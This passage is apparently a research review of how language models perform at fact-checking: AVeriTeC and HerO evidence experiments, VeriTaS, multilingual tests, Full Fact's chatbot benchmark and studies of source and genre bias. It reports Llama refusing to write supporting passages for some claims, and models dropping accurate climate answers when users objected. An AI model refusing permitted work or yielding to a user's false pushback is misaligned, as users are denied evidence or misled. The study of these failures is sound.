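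The totals for each verdict barely changed from those with the original HerO prompt. The supporting prompt moved 4% of the claims from "refuted" to "supported", and the other two prompts changed no verdict's total by more than 0.8 percentage points.

But stable totals don't establish that individual verdicts are stable, because opposite changes can cancel out. The researchers followed one claim through all four versions of the system. The claim was that the congressman Matt Gaetz had been part of a company that had to pay $75 million over hospice fraud. The supporting prompt led to "conflicting evidence", the refuting and balanced prompts to "refuted" (the official verdict), and the original prompt to "not enough evidence". The first three pieces of evidence were nearly the same in every version.

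The final model's training may also have kept the totals steady. When Yoon and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 70B on AVeriTeC's labelled claims, its accuracy rose from 54% to 75%. Such training can teach a model how common each verdict is and which kinds of claim tend to be false, as well as how to read evidence. The small model on Hugging Face's *Meta Llama 3.1 8B HerO* page was made to predict AVeriTeC verdicts. If Bakke and Heggelund used it for the last step, what it had learned about common verdicts and typical false claims could have limited the effect of the new evidence.

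### Refusals on one side

Llama sometimes refused to write the supporting passage. When asked to support the claim that 5G causes COVID-19, it replied that it could not help. With eight passages requested for each of the 500 claims, it refused at least once on 94 claims when asked to support them and on only two when asked to refute them.

Bakke and Heggelund argue that these refusals could create a negative bias, because the system would collect more material against a controversial claim than for it. The refusals may have affected their experiment less than you would expect from the 94 claims, since Llama refused only 5.3% of the supporting passages. Even for those claims, it wrote about six of the eight passages on average.

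The number also depends on what counts as a refusal. The researchers searched for phrases such as "I am unable to". In one of their examples, the model said it was unable to verify that leaked documents from the Trump administration accused Billie Eilish of destroying the country. That is an honest reply when the model is asked for evidence it doesn't have.

A model's refusal to argue for a claim does little harm to a fact-check if the claim is false, but it could hide supporting evidence if the claim is true. The published counts do not show how many of the 94 claims were true. Llama refused on only five claims with the original HerO prompt, which doesn't ask for support. Refusals would be a greater concern for a developer who wanted to collect evidence for and against every claim.

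### Why evidence mattered more in one study

The two main results come from different comparisons. DeVerna and colleagues compared no evidence with evidence that included the official verdict. In their second experiment, Bakke and Heggelund compared two overlapping sets of documents about the same claim, both drawn from a store built to exclude the fact-check. If several news reports contain the decisive fact, the set may still contain it after four of the ten documents are replaced.

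Bakke and Heggelund's first experiment is closer to the PolitiFact experiment, because it compares memory with retrieval. There, evidence changed 69% of the verdicts. Both studies are therefore consistent with the view that having relevant evidence matters a great deal, while swapping some of it for similar evidence matters less.

Accuracy also depends on the quality of the search. The PolitiFact database contained an article on nearly every claim, and the search almost always found it. In their study of where errors arise, Pavlíček and colleagues replaced small stores of annotated evidence with full collections of web or Wikipedia pages. Accuracy on the same claims fell by 17 to 29 percentage points, and letting the model search repeatedly did not recover the loss.

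### Tests with models from 2026

Usmanova and colleagues tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on 63 AVeriTeC claims, using the same prompt each time. It classified 81.0% of them correctly when given only the claim, 87.3% with the annotated evidence and 38.1% with evidence from a simple word-matching search. *ClaimCheck* (2025) lists an accuracy of 53.2% for GPT-4o without evidence on the development set, below the 61% for always answering "refuted". HerO reached 75.2% with retrieval. Opus 4.8 may therefore do better without evidence than HerO did with retrieval, although the claims date from 2021 or earlier and their fact-checks may have been in the model's training data.

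Usmanova and colleagues attribute the 49-point gap between good and poor evidence to retrieval. However, the word-matching search found only about 13% of the relevant documents, and the prompt instructed the model to answer "not enough evidence" if the evidence was insufficient. A model that did so would often have given that answer, which counted as an error whenever the official verdict was different. The low score may therefore be partly a result of following the instruction. When Opus 4.8 could request a second search, its accuracy rose to 47.6%.

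Open models can fail to judge many claims correctly even when they are given the right evidence. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) gave several open models the annotated evidence for 300 AVeriTeC claims, mixed with passages about other claims. A 9-billion-parameter model judged about 62% of the claims correctly, and a 27-billion-parameter model from the same family about 52%. The larger model declined to decide much more often and was no more accurate when it did decide.

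These scores are well below the 86% that GPT-4o reached with PolitiFact's verdicts in its prompt. The comparison is rough because the models and claims differ and the researchers oversampled the two rarest classes, but it suggests that reaching a verdict from the facts is harder than finding it in a summary. When the researchers removed the annotated evidence and left only the unrelated passages, the systems still reached a verdict on 7% to 14% of the claims.

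VeriTaS provides a stricter test of web search. Rothermel and colleagues used 1,000 claims from the first three months of 2026, many with images or videos, and blocked any source published after the claim. The models could therefore not look up the fact-check. Half of the claims were acceptable and half were false or misleading. Most of the acceptable ones were corrected versions of false claims, which language models had written from the fact-checking articles. These are the shares of correct verdicts:

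| Model | From memory | With web search |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 62.2% | 89.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 81.4% | 90.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 81.1% | 82.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 42.0% | 77.1% |
| GPT-4o | 45.3% | 59.6% |

Search helped all five models here, two of them a great deal, even without access to the answer. This is better evidence for the value of retrieval than the PolitiFact experiment, although the benefit varied widely between models.

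Answering from memory, Opus 4.6 gave fewer correct verdicts than Gemini 3 Flash, but it ranked first on the benchmark's main measure, the average squared distance from the official score. Models place each claim on a scale from −1 (false or misleading) to +1 (acceptable), with 0 for complete uncertainty. If the official score is +1, an answer of −1 gives an error of 4 and an answer of 0 gives an error of 1. One complete reversal therefore adds as much error as four answers of 0, and a model that could answer only −1, 0 or +1 should choose 0 unless it was more than 75% sure. Opus 4.6 had an average error of 0.45 and Gemini 3 Flash 0.63, which suggests that Opus was more cautious when uncertain.

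Several models also leaned towards judging claims false or misleading, which is easy to see here because there are equal numbers of acceptable and unacceptable claims. Answering from memory, Gemini 3.1 Pro had an average error of 1.21 on acceptable claims and 0.05 on unacceptable ones. Search reduced its error on acceptable claims to 0.64 and raised its error on unacceptable ones to 0.13. Opus 4.6 with search showed no such lean, with errors of 0.16 on acceptable claims and 0.20 on unacceptable ones.

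## Language, place and wording: 5,000 claims in 47 languages and Full Fact's chatbot test

PolitiFact's claims are in English and come from American politics. Many people who ask a chatbot whether something is true live in other countries, write in other languages and use their own wording. *Scaling Truth* (Qazi, Khan and colleagues, 2025) tested how much these differences matter, using 5,000 claims in 47 languages. In 2026 Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, tested whether chatbots give the same answer to the same question from one day to the next.

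### Which claims were in the test

Qazi and colleagues collected 302,288 fact-checked claims through a Google tool that searches the work of fact-checking organisations around the world, and removed 60,741 duplicates. The organisations' many intermediate ratings, such as "misleading" and "lacks context", don't mean the same thing everywhere, so the researchers kept only claims rated simply true or false. That left 137,393 claims, about 57% of the set without duplicates. Fact-checkers had rated 91% of these claims false.

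They drew 5,000 claims from this pool in proportion to each language's share of it, with equal numbers of true and false claims in each language where possible. Some languages had too few true claims, so the final set has 2,967 false claims and 2,033 true ones. The claims date from 2009 to June 2023, and 174 organisations had checked them.

The test leaves out claims with intermediate ratings, which makes it easier and means that "partly true" is never the right answer. People who consult a chatbot don't know in advance whether a claim is clear-cut, so the models would probably be less accurate on their questions.

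### The models and the prompts

The nine models had no search engine. They were three sizes of Llama 2, two Mistral models, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o and OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1-preview. Three of the four prompts imitated ordinary users by following the claim with "Is this true?", "Is this false?" or "Is this true or false?" in the claim's language.

The fourth prompt instructed the model, in English, to act as a professional fact-checker, consider ten listed points, and answer "True", "False" or "Other" with an explanation. The model was to choose "True" or "False" only when "absolutely certain". Because of the cost, o1-preview received only this prompt.

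The ordinary prompts produced free text, which people had to sort into "true", "false" and "other". Testing eight models with three prompts on 5,000 claims produced 120,000 replies, and two people labelled each one, which accounts for the paper's 240,000 human annotations. These annotations record what the models answered, while the fact-checking organisations supplied the verdicts on the claims themselves.

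### Three measures

Qazi and colleagues treat every reply without a definite verdict as an abstention and use three measures:

- Selective accuracy = correct verdicts / all definite verdicts
- Abstention-friendly accuracy = (correct verdicts + abstentions) / all claims
- Certainty rate = all definite verdicts / all claims

Here are two invented models, each judging 100 claims:

| | Cautious model | Bold model |
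|---|---|---|
| Correct | 36 | 54 |
| Incorrect | 4 | 36 |
| No verdict | 60 | 10 |
| Selective accuracy | 36/40 = 90% | 54/90 = 60% |
| Abstention-friendly accuracy | 96/100 = 96% | 64/100 = 64% |
| Certainty rate | 40% | 90% |

The cautious model scores higher on both kinds of accuracy, although it gives fewer correct verdicts. Abstention-friendly accuracy counts an abstention as a full success, so a model that never gave a verdict would score 100%. AA-Omniscience's net score gives an abstention zero points.

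### Accurate models that seldom answer

The real results resemble the invented ones. GPT-4o's selective accuracy reached 89%, but with the fact-checker prompt it gave a verdict on only 1,924 of the 5,000 claims, or 38%. Llama 7B gave a verdict on 4,417 claims (88%) with the same prompt, and its selective accuracy was around 60%. These figures imply roughly the following results for every 100 claims:

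| Model, fact-checker prompt | Correct | Incorrect | No verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 34 | 4 | 62 |
| o1-preview | 60 | 12 | 28 |
| Llama 7B | 53 | 35 | 12 |

Llama 7B gave more correct verdicts than GPT-4o, but also about eight times as many wrong ones. A program that always answered "false" would be about as accurate as Llama 7B, because 59% of the claims are false.

The reasoning model gave more correct verdicts than GPT-4o or Llama 7B, but it cost $88.75 per 1,000 claims to run, compared with $2.22 for GPT-4o and less than 10 cents for Llama 7B.

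All the models could have been trained on some of the fact-checks. Qazi and colleagues therefore ran the fact-checker prompt on another 2,112 claims, half of them true, from after the newest model's training ended in October 2023. Selective accuracy was lower on these claims. The smaller models gave verdicts less often than before, but still more often than the large ones.

### The effect of the question's wording

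The wording had a large effect on how often some models gave a verdict. These are certainty rates calculated from the paper's counts:

| Model | "True?" | "False?" | "True or false?" | Fact-checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 7B | 64% | 68% | 76% | 88% |
| Mistral 7B | 45% | 40% | 67% | 98% |
| Llama 70B | 52% | 52% | 61% | 69% |
| GPT-3.5 | 42% | 50% | 61% | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 30% | 37% | 31% | 35% |
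| GPT-4o | 42% | 44% | 42% | 38% |

Asking "Is this false?" instead of "Is this true?" made some models more willing to give a verdict and others less willing. Five of the eight models had a higher certainty rate when the question offered both options than with either one-sided question. Offering both also moderately raised selective accuracy for most models.

Qazi and colleagues found little sign that a one-sided question pushes a model towards the answer it names. The mix of errors, such as calling true claims false and false claims true, was much the same with every prompt.

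The fact-checker prompt, which told models to answer only when absolutely certain, gave every model its highest selective accuracy but moved certainty rates in opposite directions. Mistral 7B gave a verdict on 98% of the claims, while GPT-3.5 gave verdicts on far fewer claims than it had when asked "Is this true or false?"

Part of this change comes from how the annotators counted replies. With an ordinary prompt, a model could write that a claim was "likely true", which they recorded as no verdict. The fact-checker prompt made the model pick a label, and a small model might pick "True". That prompt also changed the language of the instructions, the role and the list of things to consider, so the experiment can't show which of these raised accuracy.

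A user's wording can also affect a model's answers after its first reply. IBTimes UK's *All 15 AI Models Eventually Agreed with False Climate Claims* (2026) reports on research backed by UNESCO and University College London in which 15 models gave accurate answers about the climate, then abandoned them when the user objected. Qazi and colleagues scored only one reply to each question, so their test could not detect such reversals.

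### Is this a Dunning-Kruger effect?

The Dunning-Kruger effect is a finding in psychology that less competent people tend to overestimate their ability while more competent people underestimate theirs. Qazi and colleagues see a similar pattern in the models, using selective accuracy to measure actual ability and the certainty rate to measure confidence.

The certainty rate is a poor measure of confidence, however, because the annotators counted hedged answers such as "probably false" as no verdict. When Llama 70B called a claim about infrastructure spending in South Africa "likely TRUE", they recorded an abstention. A model that assigned a 95% probability to a claim being false and wrote "almost certainly false" would be scored the same as one that had no basis for a judgment.

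Models sometimes abstain for reasons other than low confidence. Llama 70B declined to assess a claim that photographs show a bride in a revealing beaded dress, on the grounds that judging people's appearance is inappropriate. The model also didn't have the photographs. Claims that begin "This footage shows" have the same problem, and declining is often the right response when the footage is missing.

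GPT-4o gave a verdict on 38% of the claims and was right about 89% of those. The published scores don't show whether it was too cautious, because that depends on how many of the other claims it could have judged correctly. It was too cautious if it would have been right about 85% of them, but it was right to decline them if it would have managed only half, which is what guessing would achieve on a balanced set.

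The evidence that small models are overconfident is stronger. The prompt instructed Llama 7B to give a verdict only when absolutely certain, but it gave one on 88% of the claims and got about four in ten of those wrong. It may have failed to follow the instruction rather than been overconfident, but a user would receive the same wrong answers.

Selective accuracy can also mislead because each model is scored only on the claims it answered. A model that answers only the easiest third of a test will score higher than an equally able model that answers everything. To check for this, Qazi and colleagues compared the models only on claims that every model had given a verdict on, which numbered between 333 and 846 depending on the prompt. The larger models were still more accurate.

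This check makes it unlikely that the ranking by accuracy is due only to which claims each model answered. But the common set is only 7% to 17% of the claims, and they are probably easier than average, since even the most cautious model judged them. The check also can't compare the models' confidence, because every model's certainty rate on the common set is 100% by definition. Replacing selective accuracy with scores on MMLU, the multiple-choice exam, produced the same pattern, but that changes only the measure of ability.

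More capable models did not always give verdicts less often. With the prompt "Is this false?", GPT-4o gave verdicts more often than Mistral 7B. With the fact-checker prompt, o1-preview gave a verdict on 72% of the claims and was 84% accurate.

Qazi and colleagues also report more abstentions on false claims than on true ones. There were 46% more false claims than true ones, so a model that abstained at the same rate on both would also produce more abstentions on false claims. Qazi and colleagues nevertheless rule out an imbalance in the data, describing true and false claims as "evenly distributed", and suggest that conflicting information about debunked claims makes the models hesitate.

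### English and other languages

For the comparison of languages, Qazi and colleagues averaged the results of the three ordinary prompts. Selective accuracy was lower in Portuguese and Hindi than in English, by at most 4.3%. The difference in how often the models gave a verdict was much larger:

| Language of the claim | Claims | Replies with a definite verdict |
|---|---|---|
| English | 1,769 | 67% |
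| Portuguese | 734 | 58% |
| Spanish | 525 | 46% |
| Hindi | 399 | 30% |
| The 43 other languages | 1,573 | 41% |

A question in Hindi was therefore less than half as likely to get a definite answer as one in English. The gap varied by model. GPT-4o's rate was 57% in English and 30% in Hindi, while Llama 7B gave verdicts slightly more often in Portuguese than in English.

It is sensible for a model to decline more often in a language it handles badly, and doing so raised the abstention-friendly accuracy of most models. It may also have kept the gap in selective accuracy small. If the models answered only the Hindi claims that were easiest for them, their accuracy on all the Hindi claims could be much lower.

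However, the English and Hindi claims are different. Fact-checkers who work in Hindi cover different events, and perhaps more pictures and videos, which a model can't judge from text. The mix of true and false claims also differed between languages. A model that correctly judges 80% of false claims and 60% of true ones would be 70% accurate in a language with equal numbers of each, but 76% accurate in a language where 80% of the claims were false. The unequal mix could therefore create a gap between languages or hide one.

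The annotators worked from machine translations of the replies, which is another possible source of difference. A firm "no" translated as "it does not seem so" would count as an abstention.

### Global North and Global South

Two annotators also sorted the claims by whether they concerned the Global North, meaning mainly North America, Europe and the richer countries of Asia and Oceania, or the Global South. They set aside 663 claims that belonged to neither or to both. The researchers then sampled 1,000 claims from each region, half of them true, so the mix of verdicts can't explain the difference here. These are the numbers of claims on which some of the models gave a verdict:

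| Model | Global North | Global South |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 509 | 224 |
| GPT-4 | 482 | 205 |
| Llama 70B | 800 | 598 |
| o1-preview | 781 | 636 |
| Llama 7B | 958 | 872 |
| Mistral 7B | 984 | 979 |

GPT-4o gave fewer than half as many verdicts on claims about the Global South. The paper's text gives slightly different falls for some models, such as 12.4% for o1-preview, compared with 14.5 points when calculated from these counts.

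Selective accuracy fell by between 6.2% and 12.1% for o1-preview, Mixtral and the three Llama models. GPT-4o's fell by 3.9%, which could be due to chance. The large models thus handled claims about the Global South mostly by declining to judge them, while the smaller Llama models kept answering and made more mistakes.

The most likely cause is that the models' training text contained less about these countries, so the models learned less about them. But some claims may also have been harder to judge because they didn't name a place. Annotators could assign such a claim to the country of the organisation that checked it. For example, the Argentine organisation Chequeado checked the claim "We are one of the four countries that consume more sugar in the world". The annotators knew that "we" meant Argentina, but the models saw only the claim, so declining to judge it doesn't show that a model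 lacks knowledge about Argentina.

### The same claims in several languages

Translating one set of claims into several languages keeps the subjects and the mix of verdicts the same across languages. In *Poly-FEVER*, Zhang, Anjum and colleagues (2025) used Google's translation service to translate 77,973 supported and refuted claims from FEVER, ClimateFEVER and SciFact into ten other languages. They then asked models to label each claim true or false from memory.

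GPT-3.5 was right about 65.9% of the English claims and between 45.5% and 58.3% of the claims in the other languages. A revised prompt changed the results a great deal:

| Language | Original prompt | Revised prompt |
|---|---|---|
| English | 65.9% | 64.1% |
| Japanese | 55.9% | 61.2% |
| Hindi | 52.9% | 59.9% |
| Arabic | 45.5% | 60.5% |
| Thai | 56.8% | 48.0% |
| Tamil | 55.7% | 41.3% |

The gap between English and Arabic shrank from 20 points to less than 4, while the gap between English and Tamil more than doubled. A language gap measured with one prompt can therefore be partly due to that prompt.

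Other results in the study suggest problems with the format of the answers. Llama 2 70B scored 19.5% in Tamil. Random guessing between two labels would score far higher, so many of its replies were probably not usable as "true" or "false". Llama 3.1 8B scored 48.4% in English and higher in seven of the ten other languages, although Zhang and colleagues write that every model was most accurate in English.

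Ahmad, Seyedin and colleagues (2026), in *Fair Fact-Checking*, gave eight open models 1,500 claims, half true and half false, in eight languages. They avoided the problem of unusable replies by measuring how much more strongly each model favoured the word for "true" over the word for "false", rather than reading the replies. They then calculated the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen true claim scores higher than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing would give 0.5.

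Every model scored higher in English, by 0.046 on average. The gap was 0.116 and 0.130 for the two smallest models. The worst case was a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, which scored 0.857 in English and 0.523 in Arabic, hardly better than guessing. Since the claims were the same, language itself must account for at least part of the gaps, although a clumsy translation can also make a claim harder to judge.

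Ahmad and colleagues then tested whether the models lacked the facts in other languages or failed to express them. They trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict whether a claim was true from a model's internal activity. The probe scored 0.871 on the Arabic claims that the small Llama model couldn't judge, so the translations must have kept most of their meaning, and the model's internal activity contained information that its answers did not reflect. Across all the models, the researchers attribute a little over half of the language gap (0.026) to weaker information inside the model and the rest (0.021) to a failure to use it.

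They explain the failure with a simplified picture in which the model places each claim on a map and decides whether it is true by how far east it lies. True English claims lie to the east of false ones. True and false Arabic claims are also neatly separated, but the true ones lie to the north, so the model's rule can't tell them apart. Shifting and rotating the Arabic map to line up with the English one fixes this without changing the rule.

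The researchers worked out such a correction for each language from 750 of the claims and tested it on the other 750. It closed 75% of the gap on average and raised the small Llama model's score in Arabic from 0.523 to 0.841. The method needs access to a model's internal activity, so outsiders can't apply it to a closed commercial chatbot.

A language gap can also appear when the model has evidence to read. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Fact-Checking LLMs on Multilingual Evidence*, Shah (2026) gave models 190 claims in each of English, German, Greek and Romanian, first with sound evidence and then with evidence damaged in various ways. The damage reduced accuracy more in languages with less training text. Translating the Greek and Romanian claims into English closed much, but not all, of the gap.

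Damaged evidence can greatly reduce accuracy in English too. Shah found that misleading edits to the evidence cut Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy from 80.0% to 16.8%. But if an edit reverses what the evidence states, a model that correctly judges whether the edited evidence supports the claim will be marked wrong.

These newer studies show that small open models still had the gap in 2026. *Fair Fact-Checking* tested eight models with at most 70 billion parameters, so its results don't measure the gap in the leading commercial models. The gap was smaller in the larger models it tested, which gives some reason to expect a smaller gap in the commercial ones.

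### Full Fact's trial with fresh rumours

From February 2026, Full Fact's reporters asked Grok, ChatGPT and three Gemini models neutral questions about new claims just before publishing fact-checks of them, and asked again afterwards. In five months they recorded 39 major errors, 33 before publication and 6 after.

Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted a fake picture of a damaged window on a Ryanair plane as real. All three gave the correct answer once the fact-check was online. Other errors persisted. In another case, Grok stopped attributing an invented quotation to Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York, but then wrongly denied that he was the mayor.

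Full Fact doesn't report how many questions it asked, so the 39 errors can't be turned into an error rate. Of the 33 errors made before the fact-checks were published, 27 concerned pictures or videos. OpenAI objected that the prompts contained links to social media posts rather than the images, and that the test used its programming interface rather than the ChatGPT product. Google objected that the Gemini models were out of date, and said its website consistently debunked the same claims when the company tried them. The fact-checks had been published by then, so Google's retest doesn't show what its newer models would have answered on the first day.

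### The same 22 questions every day

Full Fact then built a benchmark and published the first results in October 2026 in *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*. Its staff asked leading models the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. The questions ranged from simple facts to contested subjects such as voter identification and support for asylum seekers. Full Fact tested five models, according to Disrupts' *AI chatbots fail civic fact tests, Full Fact benchmark finds*.

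People marked the answers on five criteria, which Full Fact's *A benchmark for AI to build trust* sets out:

- Factuality: the claims are accurate and represent the evidence correctly.
- Transparency: the answer cites good sources and admits uncertainty.
- Timeliness: the information is current.
- Consistency: the answer stays materially the same over time and across wordings.
- Civic responsibility: the answer is balanced on questions that matter to democracy and doesn't amplify misinformation.

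The models answered many of the questions accurately and reliably, and none repeated the central falsehood behind any of the more sensitive civic questions.

Some answers presented old information as current or missed a change in a policy or a figure. Such errors can do harm when the question is about somebody's rights or benefits. In a study by 22 media organisations, the German broadcaster DW found significant problems in 53% of the answers to its questions. One of these answers was also out of date, naming Olaf Scholz as German chancellor a month after Friedrich Merz had taken over. An outdated answer may have been correct when the model was trained, and asking the model to be more cautious won't help if nothing in the question suggests that the facts have changed.

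Several models also gave the rules of one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied everywhere in it, although England, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland have different rules on many public services. In a test by the Open Data Institute with more than 22,000 questions about British public services, a model made a similar error when it wrongly described a grant as available in Scotland. Most people in the United Kingdom live in England, so an answer based on English rules will be right for most of them, and a test that didn't ask about the other nations could easily miss the mistake.

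Answers also changed from day to day. Full Fact found clear inconsistencies in a handful of cases, including one where a model stopped giving a coherent answer.

### What repetition adds

A single test can miss errors that a chatbot makes only occasionally. If a model answers a question wrongly on one day in ten, at random, someone who asks once has a 90% chance of getting the right answer and concluding that the model is reliable on that question. Someone who asks once a day for 70 days would get about seven wrong answers, and the chance of getting none would be less than 0.1%.

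Repeating a question on different days also helps to separate kinds of error. A model that is wrong every day has probably learned something false or keeps finding the same bad source. If it is wrong until a certain date and then right, the developer may have updated the model or a search may have found a new page. Errors that come and go suggest random variation, like the verdicts that changed when Pavlíček and colleagues sent identical requests twice. The dates alone aren't enough to establish the cause, because companies can change a chatbot without announcing it.

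A model can give the same answer every time and still be wrong, for example by naming the wrong chancellor every day for ten weeks. A changed answer can also be an improvement, as when a model picks up a new policy, so the people marking the answers have to know what was correct on each day.

Asking each of the 22 questions 70 times shows precisely how a chatbot answers those questions, but it doesn't increase the number of questions tested. A model that reliably answered 18 correctly would score 82%. Even if the 22 had been drawn at random from all the civic questions people ask, the model's accuracy across all such questions could plausibly be anywhere from about 60% to 93%. Full Fact chose its questions deliberately, so even that range may not hold. A difference of one or two questions would not be enough to rank one chatbot above another.

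Full Fact also publishes its questions and the reference answers it uses for marking. This lets outsiders check the marking, but it also lets developers correct those particular answers without improving anything else, so later reports in the series will need new questions alongside the old ones. The much broader ODI test found that answer quality varied widely within every model. In that test, models became less accurate when the prompt included examples to follow, whereas on ClearFacts worked examples raised nearly every score.

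## The source and the genre of a claim: attributed statements and entertainment news

A chatbot's answer can change with the wording or language of a question, and also with the stated author of a claim. The cleanest way to test for this source bias is to show a model the same text several times and change only the stated author. Germani and Spitale (2025), in *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, did this with opinion paragraphs. They asked OpenAI's o3-mini, DeepSeek R1, xAI's Grok 2 and Mistral Large for "the right position" on 24 topics, such as mask-wearing in a pandemic, renewable energy and Taiwan's sovereignty. Each model wrote 50 paragraphs per topic, 4,800 in total.

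The same four models then rated how much they agreed with each paragraph, from 0% to 100%. Each model rated each paragraph once with no author named and once with each of nine author labels: "a person", a person from the United States, France or China, an unspecified language model, and each of the four models by name. This produced 192,000 ratings.

### What a nationality changed

When no author was given, average agreement was above 90% for every combination of writer and judge. Germani and Spitale take this as evidence that the models do not hold sharply different national ideologies. Because the ratings were already so high, adding an author label could lower them much more than it could raise them.

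The label "a person from China" had the largest effect. It lowered DeepSeek R1's average rating by 6.2 percentage points across all topics, and by much more on international politics (Taiwan, Ukraine and Gaza):

| Model | Change on international politics |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | −24.4 points |
| Grok 2 | −14.2 |
| Mistral Large | −4.5 (not statistically significant) |
| o3-mini | −2.6 |

International politics made up an eighth of the paragraphs but accounts for about half of DeepSeek R1's overall fall in agreement. On environmental topics the label had no visible effect, and on Gaza it raised R1's agreement by about a point. On healthcare, the models instead agreed less with paragraphs attributed to American authors. Attributing paragraphs to an unspecified language model changed the averages by less than one point.

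In two cases, the models' explanations suggest that they scored a paragraph by whether its opinion suited its stated author. DeepSeek R1 gave a paragraph in favour of Taiwan's independence 85% when the author was "a person" and 0% when the author was "a person from China". Its explanation was that a Chinese person would be expected to support the One-China principle. Grok 2 gave a paragraph in favour of universal healthcare 95% when the author was "a person" and 0% when the author was "a person from the USA", on the grounds that the position did not match the American system. Germani and Spitale interpret the results similarly, suggesting that models judge a text from the viewpoint they expect its author to hold.

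These ratings measure agreement with opinions, most of which have no official answer. They don't show that a nationality would change a verdict on a plain factual claim, such as the year a bridge opened.

### Identical solutions from different students

Solutions to mathematics problems do have right answers. Zhou and Di Eugenio (2025), in *Veracity Bias and Beyond*, asked models to grade the same solutions and essays several times, changing only the student's name and ethnicity or gender. As a control, they swapped neutral placeholders such as "XXXXX" and "[NAME]". These are the shares of items whose grade changed with the student's ethnicity, with the control in brackets:

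| Model | Mathematics | Coding | Essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 17% (9%) | 14% (4%) | 16.7% (0%) |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 0% (0%) | 2% (0%) | 6.7% (0%) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 6% (0%) | 18% (6%) | 10% (13.3%) |
| Llama 3 8B | 1% (0%) | 2% (0%) | 13.3% (3.3%) |

About half of GPT-4o's changes in mathematics could therefore be due to instability unrelated to ethnicity. Zhou and Di Eugenio write that changes consistently exceeded the control, but Gemini's essay grades changed more often between the placeholders than between the ethnic groups. An item also counts as changed if any one grade differs, so comparing four ethnic groups gives more chances to find a change than comparing two placeholders.

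Some of the changes did not follow a stereotype. GPT-4o gave the supposedly Black student a higher mark than the White student on 8% of the mathematics problems. In essay grading, three of the models most often favoured Hispanic students over Asian ones. But every essay figure is a multiple of one thirtieth, which suggests that there were only 30 essays. The strongest preference, 13.3%, would then be four essays. The paper marks even a 6.7% preference as statistically significant, but that would be only two essays changing in the same direction, which could easily be chance.

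Even rare changes matter. In one example, a model gave "Emily" full marks for solving 19 − 3 = 2 + r but gave "Ebony" zero for the identical solution, although its explanation for Ebony's mark worked through the same steps and also arrived at r = 14.

In a separate test, the models saw one correct and one incorrect solution and had to guess which student wrote each. GPT-3.5 credited the White student with 82% of the correct answers to one set of mathematics problems, and Black students were the least likely to get credit for correct solutions in both mathematics and coding. This shows a stereotype but not source bias, because the models guessed the author after seeing the solution, and the guess did not change its grade.

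Models also judge a text differently depending on which model is named as its author. Saraf, Rezvani Boroujeni and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations*, had ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude models each write ten blog posts and then pick the best post for each title. Claude picked its own posts 46.7% of the time without labels, 60% with correct labels and 18.5% when the labels credited its posts to Gemini. The labels on the rival posts changed too, so the false name on Claude's posts may not explain the whole drop. The test used only 30 posts, and the models judged quality rather than truth.

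### Changing the person who asks

*ConsistencyAI* (Banyas, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) varies who is asking, whereas KaBLE's prompts vary what the user believes. It asked 25 models for five facts on each of 15 topics, on behalf of 100 invented Americans of different ages, sexes and occupations. A program then scored how similar the answers were in meaning, up to a maximum of 1. The average score was 0.856, and models ranged from 0.672 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) to 0.914 (Grok 4).

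Answers vary even when the same person asks twice, so the researchers also asked each model one question 100 times with a single persona. In this control, 20 of the 25 models gave more similar answers than when the persona changed. When the researchers compared only the names of people, places and organisations, the count fell to 14, about what chance would produce. The control question was about genetically modified food, a topic on which answers were already more alike than average (0.872). If the researchers compared the control with all 15 topics, the choice of topic would explain part of the difference.

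The benchmark doesn't check whether the facts are true, so a model that told everybody the same falsehood would get a perfect score. A model would also lose points for explaining the same facts more simply to a child. When asked whether the US–Mexico border is secure, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave users under 21 simpler answers that compared border documents with a library card. Qwen3-Max's answers are harder to defend. The model began with facts about enforcement for a group of users whose average age was 39, and with geography for a group whose average age was 21.

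### Genuine entertainment news

A model can also be biased against a genre of writing. *Are LLMs More Skeptical of Entertainment News?* (Lai, 2026) tested this with genuine articles from GossipCop, a collection of real and fake stories, mostly about celebrities. DeepSeek-V3.2 sorted the articles by genre, and its labels matched those of two human coders on 93% of a sample of 400. The "hard news" articles also came from GossipCop and included stories about a toxicology report on the musician Prince and new rules for the Oscars.

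Four models read each article without any search results and answered "real" or "fake". Every article was real, so every "fake" was a false alarm:

| Model | Entertainment (1,421 articles) | Hard news (379 articles) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 17.5% | 7.4% | 10.1 points |
| GPT-5.2 | 20.9% | 12.1% | 8.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.5% | 1.3% | 0.2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.0% | 0.8% | 0.2 |

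The first two gaps are too large to be due to chance. DeepSeek and GPT-5.2 also raised false alarms about the same 135 entertainment articles, compared with about 52 expected if their errors were unrelated. Some feature of those articles must therefore have caused errors in both models.

The near-zero gaps for Claude and Gemini are harder to interpret because Lai did not report how many fake articles these two models caught. A model that called every article real would have no false alarms, and so no gap, but it would miss every fake.

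### Rewriting the articles and changing the prompt

Entertainment stories are often more emotional than other news, and that tone might cause more false alarms. To test this, Lai had DeepSeek rewrite 50 of the entertainment articles in the style of hard news. If tone alone caused the gap, false alarms should have fallen, but they fell for none of the models. GPT-5.2's rose from 11 to 16, Claude's from one to two, and Gemini's from none to one. DeepSeek's stayed at five, with three errors corrected and three new ones.

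This makes tone alone an unlikely explanation for GPT-5.2's gap, but tone may still have some effect. The rewritten articles were 40% shorter and kept only about half of the names and similar details. A story with fewer checkable details may look less credible, which could have cancelled out the benefit of a more sober style. Five false alarms are also too few to say much about DeepSeek.

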